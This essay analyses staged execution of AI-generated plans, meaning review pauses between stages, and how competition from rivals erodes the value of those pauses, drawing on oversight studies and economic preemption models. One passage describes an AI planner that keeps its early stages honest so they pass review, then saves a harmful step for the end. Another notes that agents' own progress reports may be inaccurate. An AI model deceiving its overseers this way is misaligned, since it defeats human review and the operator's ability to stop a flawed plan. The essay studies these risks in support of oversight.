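# Speed, competition and the staged execution of AI-generated plans

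## What staged execution is and what its pauses are worth

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly write plans and then carry them out. For example, OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* gives developers a template for an "execution plan" that Codex, the company's coding agent, follows from design to implementation. (A coding agent uses a language model to edit files and run commands on its own.) People also ask AI systems to plan experiments, book flights and make payments, and they often cannot tell whether a plan is good by reading it.

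The operator is the person or organisation that has the plan carried out and decides whether to pause. The operator can run the whole plan and then look at the outcome, or can use staged execution, which means carrying out the plan in separate stages and deciding after each one whether to continue, change or stop. A review pause is the time between two stages in which someone examines the results of one before the next may begin. Execution feedback is whatever the operator learns about the plan from those results.

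Software developers already oversee their agents by setting limits in advance, drafting plans jointly, watching the agents work and reviewing the work afterwards (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). A review pause moves that review to the middle of the job, when it can still change something, provided the operator has real alternatives. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a person must be able to inspect the evidence, reject or modify the plan, pause it, revoke the agent's credentials and restore a safe state. If the agent asks only after an irreversible action, the exchange is "notification rather than control".

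An irreversible step is one that the operator cannot undo, or can undo only by giving up about as much as the whole plan is worth. Researchers in automated planning encountered this problem long before language models. *User-Guided Interleaving of Planning* explains that a planner that only simulates its steps can back out of a dead end without losing anything, while one that acts as it plans must find another step that reverses the mistake. Sometimes no such step exists. For example, a vehicle that has taken the wrong path may not have enough fuel to return.

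### Planning, evaluation and execution as separate jobs

Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* proposes a way of organising AI systems that suits staged execution. He contrasts it with the "unitary agent" of much writing on AI safety, a single system that has its own goal, forms a plan internally, perhaps in a form nobody can read, and then acts on it. An open agency separates these jobs. People give a goal as a prompt to several generative models, which return a variety of plans. Other models help people choose a plan by criticising and comparing the proposals. Different agents then carry it out in small steps, within a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors follow the results and help revise the plan.

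For a factory, one of Drexler's examples, the planning models might propose several sites and layouts, each with costs and dates. If critics find that one proposal depends on a permit that will not arrive in time, the operator picks another. Construction agents then order only the groundwork. Monitors report how far the ground has settled and what the work has cost, and the planners revise the design before anyone orders machinery.

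Drexler writes that the model fits best where the equivalent human task requires coordinating many skills and technologies over time, as in building a factory, deploying a communication system or developing a drug. He accepts that unitary agents may be both efficient and unproblematic for tasks that individual humans do with fast decision cycles, such as playing board games or driving cars. This distinction is sensible, but it is based on how quickly decisions must be made within a task and leaves out the pressure to finish before competitors. Developing a drug takes years, and a company can still lose the market by finishing a few months after a competitor.

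He also cautions that the architecture describes roles, and that one very capable model could in principle fill any or all of them. Because the architecture doesn't require weak components, whatever safety it offers comes from the independence of the evaluators and monitors and from the small size of each step.

One commenter on Drexler's post thought the decision-making was too slow to defeat a hostile AI, and perhaps not fast or cheap enough for the jobs people will want AI to do. Another replied that AI models could do the evaluating, so that the system ran in real time, at perhaps 10 to 20 times the hardware cost. But this gains speed by removing the person from the review, and it is unclear who would then notice a blind spot shared by the planner and the evaluator. A third commenter pointed out that time limits, budgets and human gatekeeping would also work on a unitary agent. This is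 right about staging, since an operator can impose review pauses on a single agent. Drexler's proposal adds a separation between the system that proposes a stage and the system that reports on it.

### What early results can show

A plan implies predictions about what should happen at intermediate stages, and an operator can check these without following the planner's reasoning. Suppose an AI system proposes a new method for firming up the ground under the factory, for reasons that no engineer on the project understands. If the method works, treated test plots should settle less than untreated soil within six weeks, which a surveyor can measure. The plan could fail this test, so passing it is some evidence that the method works, and failing it counts against the plan however persuasive the reasoning was.

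A bare argument offers no such occasion. Someone who doubts a long case for some conclusion can examine its steps, but each step is one more claim, and judging it takes the very competence that the reader lacked to begin with. Nothing happens in the world between the premises and the conclusion. (An argument that yields a measurable prediction partway is an exception, because somebody can then plan an experiment.)

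This matters because the evidence so far suggests that people judge plans badly on paper. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave 126 people maths and trivia questions with step-by-step plans written by language models. Each of the 300 questions had two plans. Participants said which plan they expected to help more, then worked through one of the two, chosen at random. The researchers used accuracy and speed to estimate which plan helped more. The preferred plan was the more helpful one in 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, little better than chance. Six reward models, which are programs trained to score answers for helpfulness, picked the more helpful plan between 51% and 60% of the time. People tended to prefer plans that were short and that echoed the wording of the question, but neither feature predicted success.

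In the same experiment, an AI agent's success at executing the plans predicted which plan would help people in 57% of the maths cases and 63% of the trivia cases, so a trial by a stand-in was only modestly better than reading the plans. A bad result also does not always point to a bad plan. When Balepur and colleagues looked through 100 failed attempts, they found that the steps were often valid but poorly executed. These were three-minute puzzles. Readers have more chances to misjudge a larger plan, though experts may also read it more carefully.

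*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tests plans closer to real size. It recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for studies of language models, 24 from an AI system and 19 from human experts, without telling them which were which. Each project took about 100 hours. Expert reviewers had scored the ideas on paper beforehand, and other experts scored the finished work. On a ten-point scale of effectiveness, the AI ideas fell from 6.0 to 4.1, while the human ideas stayed at 4.8. When each idea counts once, the human ideas' final lead is not statistically significant, but the difference in how much the two groups' scores changed is. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work. Reviewers of the finished projects had the experimental results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that almost no one had raised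 before.

The ideas all concerned prompting techniques and came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model several generations old, so the size of the gap may well have changed. A more important limit for staged execution is that Si and colleagues compared proposals only with completed projects. Their result shows how much reviewing a proposal misses, but not how much of that the first 20 hours of work would have revealed.

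In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people supervised AI agents that planned and then performed simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making card payments. Plausible-looking plans easily led the participants to misplace their trust. The agents did well when the plan was good and a participant took part in the execution when necessary.

### Where early results mislead

Drug development has used staged execution for decades, and its record shows how a flawed plan can get through a review. In phase 2 clinical trials, a few hundred patients take the drug, usually for a short time, and researchers often measure laboratory values. In phase 3, researchers typically follow 300 to 3,000 patients for longer and measure whether they live longer or feel better. *22 Case Studies* (2017), from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes 22 products with promising phase 2 results that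 phase 3 did not confirm. Fourteen proved ineffective, one unsafe, and seven both.

Some flaws appear only after the first stage has ended. Bitopertin, a drug for schizophrenia, reduced symptoms such as social withdrawal by 25% relative to placebo in an eight-week trial. Later trials followed patients for a year or more, and two of them found no significant benefit.

In other cases the first stage succeeds, but by the wrong measure. Torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol in phase 2, as its makers intended. It did so again in a phase 3 trial with more than 15,000 participants, but those who took it were 25% more likely to suffer a major cardiac event and 58% more likely to die than those on placebo. A reviewer who watched only cholesterol would have approved every stage. Small rises in blood pressure had sometimes appeared in phase 2, which was a hint of the danger.

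The FDA chose its cases as illustrations, so they give no failure rate. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* reports that roughly half of the drugs that enter late-stage development fail during or after the decisive trials, mostly over safety or effectiveness. Early reviews in medicine evidently let through many drugs that later fail. They also stop many, because about nine in ten drugs that reach human testing never get as far as an application for approval. These figures don't show how good the reviews are, because nobody knows how many of the abandoned drugs would have worked. Torcetrapib at least faced another check, phase 3, before it could go on sale, but many plans have no equivalent.

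The lesson about misleading measures applies fairly directly to AI-generated plans. Medicine is easier in one respect, because a molecule does not behave differently when someone is testing it. An AI planner with its own aims might propose early stages that go as promised and save the harmful step for the end. One commenter on Drexler's post argued for this reason that a written plan is never sufficient evidence, and that engineers should also examine the model's internal activity from when it produced the plan. Another expected the pressure against deception to be stronger, because deception leaves traces in the logs and people stop using a model once they catch it deceiving them. That pressure does little to deter a planner whose early stages are honest, because its record stays clean until the harmful step. Execution feedback from the earlier stages is then worthless, or harmful if it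 has made the operator confident.

A dishonest or merely sloppy progress report does damage even in much less extreme cases. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that users who want to know what an agent did must either rely on its own account, which may be inaccurate, or read through the execution trace themselves. The surveyor's measurement in the factory example was useful because it did not come from the planner.

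### A pause in numbers

Suppose an AI-generated plan gains the operator 100 if it is sound and loses 300 if it is flawed and carried through. The chance of a flaw is 20%. The operator can act without a pause or hold one review after the first stage. The detection rate, which is the probability that a review pause exposes a flaw if the plan has one, is 80%. Stopping after the review loses the operator 20 for the work already done. These figures are invented, and the unit does not matter.

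Acting without a pause is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 80 − 60 = 20.

With the pause, three outcomes are possible. The table shows how much each contributes to the expected value at detection rates of 80% and 20%.

| Outcome | Result | Detection rate 80% | Detection rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan is sound and goes ahead | +100 | 0.80 × 100 = 80 | 0.80 × 100 = 80 |
| Plan is flawed, review catches it | −20 | 0.16 × −20 = −3.2 | 0.04 × −20 = −0.8 |
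| Plan is flawed, review misses it | −300 | 0.04 × −300 = −12 | 0.16 × −300 = −48 |
| Expected value with the pause | | 64.8 | 31.2 |
| Gain over acting without a pause | | 44.8 | 11.2 |

The pause is worth 44.8 with good reviews, which find 80% of flaws, and 11.2 with poor ones, which find 20%. A review helps only when the plan has a flaw and the review finds it, and it then reduces the loss from 300 to 20. With a 0.2 chance of a flaw and a detection rate of d, the pause is therefore worth 0.2 × d × (300 − 20) = 56d. Late-appearing flaws and patient deceivers push d, and so the value of the pause, towards zero. An irreversible first stage can also make the pause less valuable, because if stopping loses nearly as much as failing, even a perfect review saves little.

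A passed review is also better evidence that a plan is sound when the detection rate is higher. With a detection rate of 80%, the chance that a plan is flawed drops from 20% before review to 4.8% after it passes (0.04 out of 0.84). With a rate of 20%, it drops only to 16.7% (0.16 out of 0.96), so an operator would be wrong to treat the pass as clearance.

The example leaves out false alarms. Stopping a sound plan turns a gain of 100 into a loss of 20, so wrongly stopping a share f of sound plans reduces the pause's value by 0.8 × f × 120 = 96f. At f = 10%, the value falls from 44.8 to 35.2 with the good review and from 11.2 to 1.6 with the poor one. Real reviews will have some false alarms, since clumsy execution can make a valid plan look bad, so the original values are somewhat high.

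No study supplies the rates of 80% and 20%, but recent experiments make it plausible that reviews vary this widely. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, defective in a way that made the automatic checks fail, or defective in a way that passed them. Participants readily caught the defects that failed the checks. They often missed the defects that passed, while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault or misread the evidence when they had it. Better displays may not help much. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and raised their confidence, but had no meaningful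 effect on their accuracy. The detection rate therefore depends heavily on whether the first stage can fail in a way that people notice, which an operator can partly control by choosing where to put the pause.

So far we have assumed that the pause takes no time and that nobody else is involved. But each pause raises the risk of preemption, in which a rival takes the prize before the operator finishes. The window, the period in which the plan can still succeed, may close during the review. A completed stage can also reveal the plan to others, who may use the pause to copy or block it. An operator who considers only the expected gain will keep the pause as long as these pressures together reduce that gain by less than 44.8, or by less than 11.2 if reviews are poor.

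Delay sometimes brings gains, which should be weighed against the losses it causes. The value of waiting is the expected gain from delaying an irreversible step until the operator knows more. A second-mover advantage is a gain from acting after a rival, for instance by learning from its mistakes.

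## How a faster rival changes the value of pausing

The case of an investor with no rivals isolates the value of waiting. Suppose only she can buy a certain project for 60, and she cannot resell it. The project is also worth 60 today, so buying it now has zero net present value and gains her nothing. The project's value changes unpredictably from day to day. If she waits until it reaches some higher threshold x, she gains x − 60, but only later and perhaps never. The theory of real options, which treats a chance to invest as something worth holding on to, allows for the delay by multiplying the gain by (60/x)^β. The exponent β is greater than 1. It is larger when the investor is impatient or the opportunity may lapse, and smaller when the project's value swings widely.

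With β = 3, a plan to invest when the project's value reaches 70 is worth 10 × (60/70)³ = 6.3. A threshold of 90 is worth 30 × (60/90)³ = 8.9, and one of 120 is worth 7.5. The best threshold is always β/(β − 1) times the cost, which here is 1.5 × 60 = 90, so the investor should wait until the project is worth 90. When the project is worth only the 60 it costs, buying at once would gain her nothing, but the chance to wait is worth 8.9.

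The investor waits for conditions to change, while the operator pauses to check whether the plan already has a flaw. Both benefit from postponing a commitment, but either can lose the opportunity to a rival in the meantime.

### Racing to go first

Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole published the standard model of such a race in 1985. Two firms can each adopt a new technology once, and its price falls every year. Both would like to wait for a lower price, but the first to adopt earns a monopoly profit until the other follows. Adoption is irreversible, so the first firm can't back out, and the second does better to wait until the technology is cheap enough to be worth having in a shared market.

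*Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2016) plots, for particular values, its model of two firms racing to adopt a technology. If we read the rates as yearly, interest is 2% and the technology costs 1 at the start and gets about 8% cheaper each year. A firm that has it alone earns 0.03 a year, and two firms that both have it earn 0.012 each. A firm that was certain of going first would wait 15 years, pay 0.30, and gain 0.36 in today's money. The other firm would adopt after about 26 years and gain only 0.28. It would therefore rather adopt just before year 15, but then its rival would rather adopt just before that, and so on. The undercutting stops soon after year 7, when the first adopter pays 0.56, nearly twice as much as it would have paid in year 15, and gains 0.28, the same as the second adopter.

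Under rent equalisation, the race to be first continues until being first is worth no more than being second. Fudenberg and Tirole's model has no uncertainty, but *Non-Exclusive Real Options and the Principle of Rent-Equalisation* shows that the principle also holds when profits vary randomly.

The result depends on the firms being unable to make binding promises. In an earlier model by Jennifer Reinganum, firms commit in advance to adoption dates, and the race to preempt disappears. For some parameter values, Fudenberg and Tirole also found an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) in which both firms wait and adopt together at a late date. Two operators carrying out similar AI-generated plans face much the same race if each can see the other's progress, neither can bind itself to a schedule, and going first brings a large reward. They would then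 cut their review pauses even though both would be better off if neither did.

Firms seldom know each other so well. Lambrecht and Perraudin (1999), in *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information*, studied firms that know their own costs but can only guess at a rival's, in a market with room for one. They give the example of Wal-Mart, which opened its early stores in towns too small for a second discount retailer. In their model, a firm that fears a rival should invest when the project is worth

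(β + h) / (β + h − 1) times its cost,

where h measures how likely the rival is to act next. Roughly, it is the percentage chance that a rival who has not yet invested will do so as the project's value rises by 1%. Because h is simply added to β, fear of a rival has the same effect as impatience. For our investor, with β = 3 and a cost of 60, the threshold falls from 90 with no rival to 72 when h is 3 and to about 64 when h is 12. With several similar rivals, h is multiplied by their number.

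With infinitely many rivals, the firm invests as soon as the project is worth what it costs. It does the same with a single rival if the two firms have equal costs and know it, because each tries to invest just before the other. An operator who is unsure about its rivals can therefore wait somewhat longer than Fudenberg and Tirole's firms.

### The number of rivals

Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, considered firms that keep adding capacity in a shared market, and concluded that competition drastically erodes the value of waiting and leads them to invest very near the point of zero net present value. Steg (2024), in *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, restates a version of this model that yields an explicit threshold. Let p* be the price at which a new unit of capacity just pays for itself, and let γ be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price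 falls by 1%. New capacity lowers the price of everything on the market. One of n equal firms sells only 1/n of that output, so it bears only 1/n of the damage. It therefore invests when the price reaches

p* × nγ / (nγ − 1).

At that price, the value of a new unit of capacity exceeds its cost by a fraction 1/(nγ − 1) of that cost. The table uses an elasticity of 1.5.

| Number of firms | Required excess of value over cost |
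|---|---|
| 1 | 200% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 20 | 3% |

Most of the drop comes with the second firm. These figures do not measure how a rival affects a review pause, because Grenadier's firms decide in advance how they will respond to demand and do not react to each other, so none of them fears preemption. The monopolist also holds out for 200% to avoid pushing down its own price, which is not a concern for an operator pursuing a single prize.

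Economists disagree about what happens when the firms can react. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, pointed out that Grenadier's thresholds are then no longer an equilibrium, since any firm could invest a little sooner and take the growth the others were waiting for. They describe an equilibrium in which the option to delay is worth nothing. Steg obtained the same result for two firms that invest whenever the price passes a fixed level, but he also found equilibria in which waiting keeps some value. In these, if the larger firm expands early, both firms will invest at lower prices from then on, which cuts the larger firm's future profits and makes the early expansion pointless.

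Grenadier's assumption suits some markets better than others. Chevalier-Roignant, Huchzermeier and Trigeorgis (2010), in *Market-Entry Sequencing under Uncertainty*, consider it a good benchmark for large industries where firms plan in isolation and no single firm's decision much affects the others. Adding firms does not always intensify the race. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, show that if the late investors race each other hard enough, the earlier ones lose their reason to preempt, and several firms invest at once.

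For AI-generated plans, I would take only the direction of the effect from this literature. Rivals reduce the value of waiting, often by a lot, but how much value remains depends on what they can see and how they respond.

### Being first or being right

In all these models the investor can see the project's current value. An operator in a review pause, however, is trying to find out whether the plan works at all. Bai (2022) analyses a race with this kind of uncertainty in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*.

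Two players are considering the same project, which is either good or bad. At any moment, each can act, which is irreversible, or drop out, which pays 0. Until then, they can study the project at a cost of c per unit of time. Studying a good project may produce a breakthrough, which arrives at rate a and proves the project is good. Studying a bad project may produce a breakdown, which arrives at rate b and proves it is bad. Breakdowns arrive faster than breakthroughs, so a player who has received neither signal gradually becomes more optimistic. Neither player sees the other's signals or moves.

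In one of Bai's numerical examples, the first player to act gains 1 from a good project and the second gains 0.3. On a bad project, the first player loses 1 and the second loses 1.7. If they act at the same moment, each gains 0.5 from a good project and loses 1.5 on a bad one.

A player with no rival would study the project until she was confident enough to act, and anyone who knew the numbers could predict when that would be. With a rival, this cannot be an equilibrium, because the rival would act just before that moment. Bai's players therefore study for a while and then, if they have still heard nothing, stop and act at a random time. In practice the timing need not be truly random, as long as the rival cannot predict it.

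During this random phase, a player must be indifferent between acting now and studying for a moment longer. Let p be her belief that the project is good. Let f be the rate at which the rival is acting at that moment, F the chance that it has acted already, and Δ the amount that a player loses by coming second, with subscripts H for a good project and L for a bad one. The payoff to the first player from a bad project is u_L, which is negative. Then

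c + p·f_H·Δ_H + (1 − p)·f_L·Δ_L = (1 − p)·b·(−u_L + F_L·Δ_L).

The left side is what the player gives up by studying for another moment, which is the expense of the study plus the chance that the rival acts in that moment multiplied by what the player would then lose. The right side is the benefit of studying, which is the chance that a breakdown arrives in time multiplied by the loss it prevents. An operator deciding whether to extend a review pause has to weigh the same two amounts.

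Studying has a downside even when it is free, because c is only one of the terms on the left. Bai argues that optimistic players may therefore act at once without studying, even when c is zero. If the rival is going to act immediately, a player who studies for even an instant is certain to come second, and she learns almost nothing in that instant.

I think this argument overstates the case, because it compares acting at once only with a very short delay. A patient player could accept second place, study for free until she knew whether the project was good, and act only if it was. With the payoffs above, this is worth 0.3p. Acting at once alongside the rival is worth 0.5p − 1.5(1 − p), which is larger only if p is above 88%, whereas Bai's condition holds from 75%. Bai also describes an equilibrium in which less confident players choose at random between acting and dropping out, again without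 studying, and claims that it too survives when study is free. Each player expects to gain nothing in that equilibrium, so a patient player would do better to study and accept second place. In this model, only players who are already very confident can be expected to ignore free information, unless long delays reduce payoffs in some other way.

The objection holds only if coming second is better than dropping out. Bai also considers races in which coming second is worse, even if the project is good. In such a race, a player who expects her rival to act immediately should drop out whatever she might learn, so learning has no value to her. There is also an equilibrium in which both players study up to a time limit and then give up. The longer a player goes without news, the more likely it is that a good project has already gone to her rival. A winner-takes-all race can therefore make people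 abandon a plan they would otherwise have finished checking, as well as make them hurry.

As the number of rivals grows, the range of beliefs at which anyone studies before acting shrinks towards nothing, unless the gap between the first and second prizes shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rivals.

These results depend heavily on the moves being private. A player cannot stop and reconsider when her rival acts, because she does not find out. Bai contrasts this with a model by Catherine Bobtcheff and colleagues in which players can see a rival invest but may not see it quit. In that model, a player who is first to be ready to invest has to consider whether her rival quit after bad news, so she gathers more information before investing. Even when Bai lets each player see the other's moves immediately, the race continues in an equilibrium where both stop studying at random times.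 If one quits, the other does too, and if one acts, the other goes back to studying as though she were alone.

Irreversibility matters just as much, because a player who could withdraw with little loss would act first, claim the prize, and study afterwards. AI-generated plans differ greatly in how easily they can be undone. An operator can often roll back a software update within the hour, while laying a factory's foundations or leaking a document is permanent. Bai's model therefore fits plans with irreversible steps far better.

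Bai also assumes that the two players' signals are independent once we know whether the project is good. Operators who use the same AI model to plan and review may well make the same mistakes, in which case a rival's confidence is poor evidence that the plan is sound. Scientific research is closer to Bai's model, since scientists rarely see a rival's unpublished results, and structural biologists race each other to publish.

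### A laboratory test

Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, ran a race like Lambrecht and Perraudin's in a laboratory. Their 72 subjects, undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, watched the value of an investment rise or fall by 3% five times a second. In each round they drew a private cost between 50 and 80. A subject could press the space bar to earn the current value minus her cost, but the opportunity could vanish at any step. The subjects played ten rounds alone, then 25 rounds in randomly formed groups of three, 600 groups in all, in which only the first to invest earned anything. Nobody learned what the others had done until the round was over.

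Half the subjects had an investment for which waiting was more valuable. In theory, a lone investor should wait until the investment is worth 1.8 times her cost in that condition and 1.5 times in the other, or 117 and 97.5 if her cost is 65. In a group of three, the same investor should invest at roughly 70 in either condition.

As predicted, competition led investors to act at lower values. Lone investors acted at a median value of about 87 in the condition that favoured waiting and about 80 in the other. In groups of three, the median was 66 or 67 in both conditions. The subject with the lowest cost won about 80% of the time, as expected if everyone waits for the value to reach a threshold that rises with their cost.

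Other results did not fit the theory. Lone investors mostly invested well before the theory predicts, so impatience explains some of the haste even without a rival. In the groups, an investor's markup (the value at which she invests minus her cost) should fall by about 1 for every 3 by which her cost rises, but the subjects' markups hardly varied with cost. The prediction did better when Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to the rounds with more money at stake, so the subjects may just have had little reason to be careful when their costs were high. In simulations, using a constant markup cost them less than a cent per round.

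The markups also shrank with practice, by about 0.1 points per round in one condition and 0.2 in the other. They started at 7 to 8, almost exactly the equilibrium for people who use a constant markup, and drifted below it. The subjects then played ten more rounds alone. In the condition that favoured waiting, they invested at an average of 79, compared with 96 before the competition, a drop that Anderson and colleagues attribute to the intervening races. The average barely changed in the other condition (80.9 before and 80.5 after), so this is weak evidence that people keep acting hastily once their rivals have gone.

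The experiment tests whether people wait for a better moment to invest, which is different from pausing to check a plan. The subjects could see the value of the investment, and the software did not let them invest at a loss. So the results show that people give up profitable delay when they have rivals, but not whether they also accept a greater risk of disaster. We also can't learn much about how a large company would behave from rounds played for a few cents. I expect a company would calculate more carefully, but its managers and investors would also press it to act quickly.

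### The break-even chance of preemption

Now suppose the running example includes a rival who, by acting during the review pause, takes the whole prize, so the operator loses the 20 it has already spent. We also assume that an operator who skips the pause always finishes before the rival, which favors speed.

With a detection rate of 80%, the pause was worth 64.8 without rivals. If the chance of preemption is q, it is worth

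(1 − q) × 64.8 − q × 20 = 64.8 − 84.8q.

Acting without a pause is worth 20, so pausing is better as long as q, the probability of preemption, is below 44.8/84.8, or 53%. With a detection rate of 20%, the pause is worth 31.2 − 51.2q, and pausing is better only while q is below 11.2/51.2, or 22%. A perfect review would raise the limit only to 58%. Above that limit, acting immediately is better than pausing for any review, even though one plan in five is flawed.

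A longer pause raises the chance of preemption. If rivals arrive at random at an average rate r, the chance that at least one arrives during a pause of length t is 1 − exp(−rt). This is 22% when rt is about 0.25 and 53% when rt is 0.75. The table gives the longest pause worth taking when a rival arrives once a year on average. It includes reviews that wrongly stop 10% of sound plans.

| Review | Gain from pausing without rivals | Break-even chance of preemption | Longest worthwhile pause |
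|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 80% of flaws | 44.8 | 53% | 9 months |
| Finds 80%, stops 10% of sound plans | 35.2 | 47% | 7.6 months |
| Finds 20% of flaws | 11.2 | 22% | 3 months |
| Finds 20%, stops 10% of sound plans | 1.6 | 4% | 2 weeks |

Since only the product rt matters, if rivals arrive twice as often, pauses must be half as long, and every time in the last column halves. But some reviews can't be shortened. The test plots in the factory example needed six weeks to settle, however quickly an AI system had drawn up the plan. With the better review and no false alarms, that wait is worthwhile if rivals arrive less often than once every eight weeks on average. If the test would find only 20% of flaws, the wait is worthwhile only if rivals arrive less often than about once every 24 weeks.

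These are the longest pauses that still beat having no pause, and the best length is usually shorter. Suppose the detection rate is already 80% and the chance of preemption is small. If a longer pause raises the chance of preemption by one percentage point, the operator loses about 0.85, while each extra percentage point of detection gains about 0.56. The longer pause is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the detection rate by at least 1.5 points.

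The example also assumes that the operator bears the whole loss of 300 if a flawed plan goes through. Suppose it bears only 100 and other people bear the rest. Acting without a pause is then worth 60 to the operator, and pausing with the better review is worth 72.8. The break-even chance of preemption falls from 53% to 14%, although the plan is as dangerous as before. An operator in this position will skip a review that would be worth having if everyone's losses counted.

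The assumption of a fixed arrival rate is the weakest part of this calculation. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* notes that models with randomly arriving rivals favour earlier investment but don't explain why the rivals enter. A rival who expects the operator to rush has more reason to rush too. In Bai's model, for some beliefs, there is one equilibrium in which both players study and another in which neither does. The rate r therefore depends partly on what each operator expects of the other, and an agreement between them could lower it.

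The calculation also assumes that whoever acts first wins the prize. But the rival's plan may be flawed too, in which case an operator still reviewing its own plan has a second-mover advantage. In some research races, such as those modelled by Helen Weeds, firms hold back for fear of setting off a contest.

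## When waiting and checking are an advantage

Some products, such as the ulcer drug Zantac, succeed because they came second. The first firm in a new market has to learn the local rules, find the customers and make the early mistakes. A later firm can spend less by watching the first. If the saving is large enough, competition makes firms slower to act.

### Waiting for a rival to pay

*Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) models two identical firms that can each enter a new market once. The first to enter earns the market's whole profit until the second enters, and then they split it equally. The second firm pays less to enter because it has learned from the first.

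The outcome depends on the ratio of the follower's cost to the leader's. Suppose the leader pays 100 and the follower pays 50. The follower gets half the market for half the cost, so it wants to enter at the same level of demand as a firm that pays 100 for the whole market. By the time either firm is willing to lead, the other is ready to follow at once, so the leader never has the market to itself and pays the full cost for half of it. When the follower's cost is at most half the leader's, both firms prefer to be second at every level of demand.

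In the paper's numerical example, interest is 4% and the market's profit grows by 2% a year on average, with large random swings. If entry costs 100, a firm without rivals enters when the market yields 4.85 a year. Two rivals both hold off until it yields 9.7, exactly twice as much. Even then neither is certain to enter. Each enters at a random time, at a rate λ that leaves the other indifferent between leading and waiting:

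x/2 − rK₁ = λ(K₁ − K₂).

Here x is the market's yearly profit, r is the interest rate, and K₁ and K₂ are the leader's and follower's costs. The left side is what a firm loses by waiting a year. The right side is the chance that the rival goes first, multiplied by the saving from following it. When the market yields 10 a year, half of it is 5 and the interest on 100 is 4, so waiting costs 1 a year. Following saves 50, so each firm enters at a rate of 2% a year. Starting from that level of demand, the chance that either firm has entered after four years is about 15%.

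If demand starts low, this standoff destroys 38.5% of the value that a single firm would get by entering at the best time. Deciding in advance which firm goes first reduces the loss to 27.7%, with the designated leader entering as soon as the market yields 9.7.

But if the second firm saves only a little, both firms would rush to enter a market that starts small. When the leader pays 60 and the follower 50, they race to enter once the market yields 2.21 a year, although a firm without rivals would wait for 2.91. Going second is better only above 4.14, where the follower would enter so soon that leading isn't worth the extra cost, and a market that starts small reaches 2.21 first.

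For many AI-generated plans, going first probably costs much more than copying, because writing the plan is cheap and most of the expense lies in trying it out. An operator who can read a rival's results and copy what worked may pay far less than half of what the rival paid. But neither firm in this model examines anything during the delay, so it is not a review pause. If every operator waits for another to run the first stage, nobody gets any execution feedback.

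### Holding back to avoid a race

Rivals may also hold back when the winner takes everything. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) considers two firms that can each start a research project. The first to make the discovery gets a patent, and the other gets nothing. Neither can undo the decision to start, and the value of the patent rises and falls unpredictably, so both have a reason to wait. The discovery comes at a random time after a firm starts, so a firm that starts late can still win.

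Once one firm starts, the other can no longer wait safely, because the first could win the patent at any moment. The second firm may therefore start immediately, leaving the first with only a very short lead in an expensive race that it set off. If the first firm foresees this, it may prefer not to start. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack for most of the race and sprint only near the end.

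In an earlier draft under the same title, Weeds (1999) worked through two cases that differ only in how much the patent's value fluctuates. A project costs 1 to start and 0.4 a year to run, and a lone project takes five years on average to succeed. The table shows how valuable the patent must be before firms start.

| | Volatility 15% | Volatility 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One firm without a rival | 5.20 | 8.12 |
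| First firm to start in a race | 3.48 | 4.11 |
| Both firms, if they hold back together | not an equilibrium | 10.6 |

With the wider swings, two rivals can wait longer than a firm with no rival. They also wait longer than is best for them. If they cooperated fully, they would stagger their projects and start the first one sooner.

The race starting at 4.11 is still an equilibrium in the second case. Weeds sets it aside because both firms do better by waiting for 10.6, and calls attacking as a means of defence "somewhat irrational". This dismisses the race too quickly, because a firm that expects its rival to start at 4.11 has good reason to start first, and nothing in the model makes the firms trust each other. Waiting for 10.6 also requires that each firm can see the other start and respond immediately, which is unlikely where laboratories work in secret.

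Firms are more likely to hold back when the patent's value is very uncertain and when discoveries come slowly after a project starts. Quick discoveries make an early start more valuable, so if AI systems shorten the time between starting a project and finishing it, they would push firms towards racing.

Restraint has a different basis in the equilibria that Steg found for two firms that keep adding capacity to a shared market. Either firm invests when the price reaches

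p* + c/q,

where p* is again the price at which new capacity just pays for itself, q is the larger firm's capacity, and c measures how patient the firms are. Every investment made above p* earns a positive return. If the larger firm expands early, q rises and the threshold falls, which is why early expansion does not pay. The smaller firm therefore grows first until it catches up, and then they grow together. Neither has to threaten a special punishment or remember who broke a promise, because the rule depends only on how large each firm is now.

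This patience has a limit. If the elasticity of demand is 1.5, as before, and the firms start at equal size, the threshold can exceed p* by at most 50%. Once both firms have doubled in size, the excess has halved. The mechanism also works only if rivals can observe each other's capacity and have future profits to lose. It might restrain companies that release one AI-planned product after another, but it gives an operator no reason to wait when there is a single prize.

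### What the runner-up gets

How much a rival can take by going first can partly be measured. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured it in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Before publishing, a team must deposit its structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that hides the details until release, usually two to six months later. If two teams deposit structures of the same or a very similar protein before either is public, they must have been racing, and neither can have copied the other's finished result.

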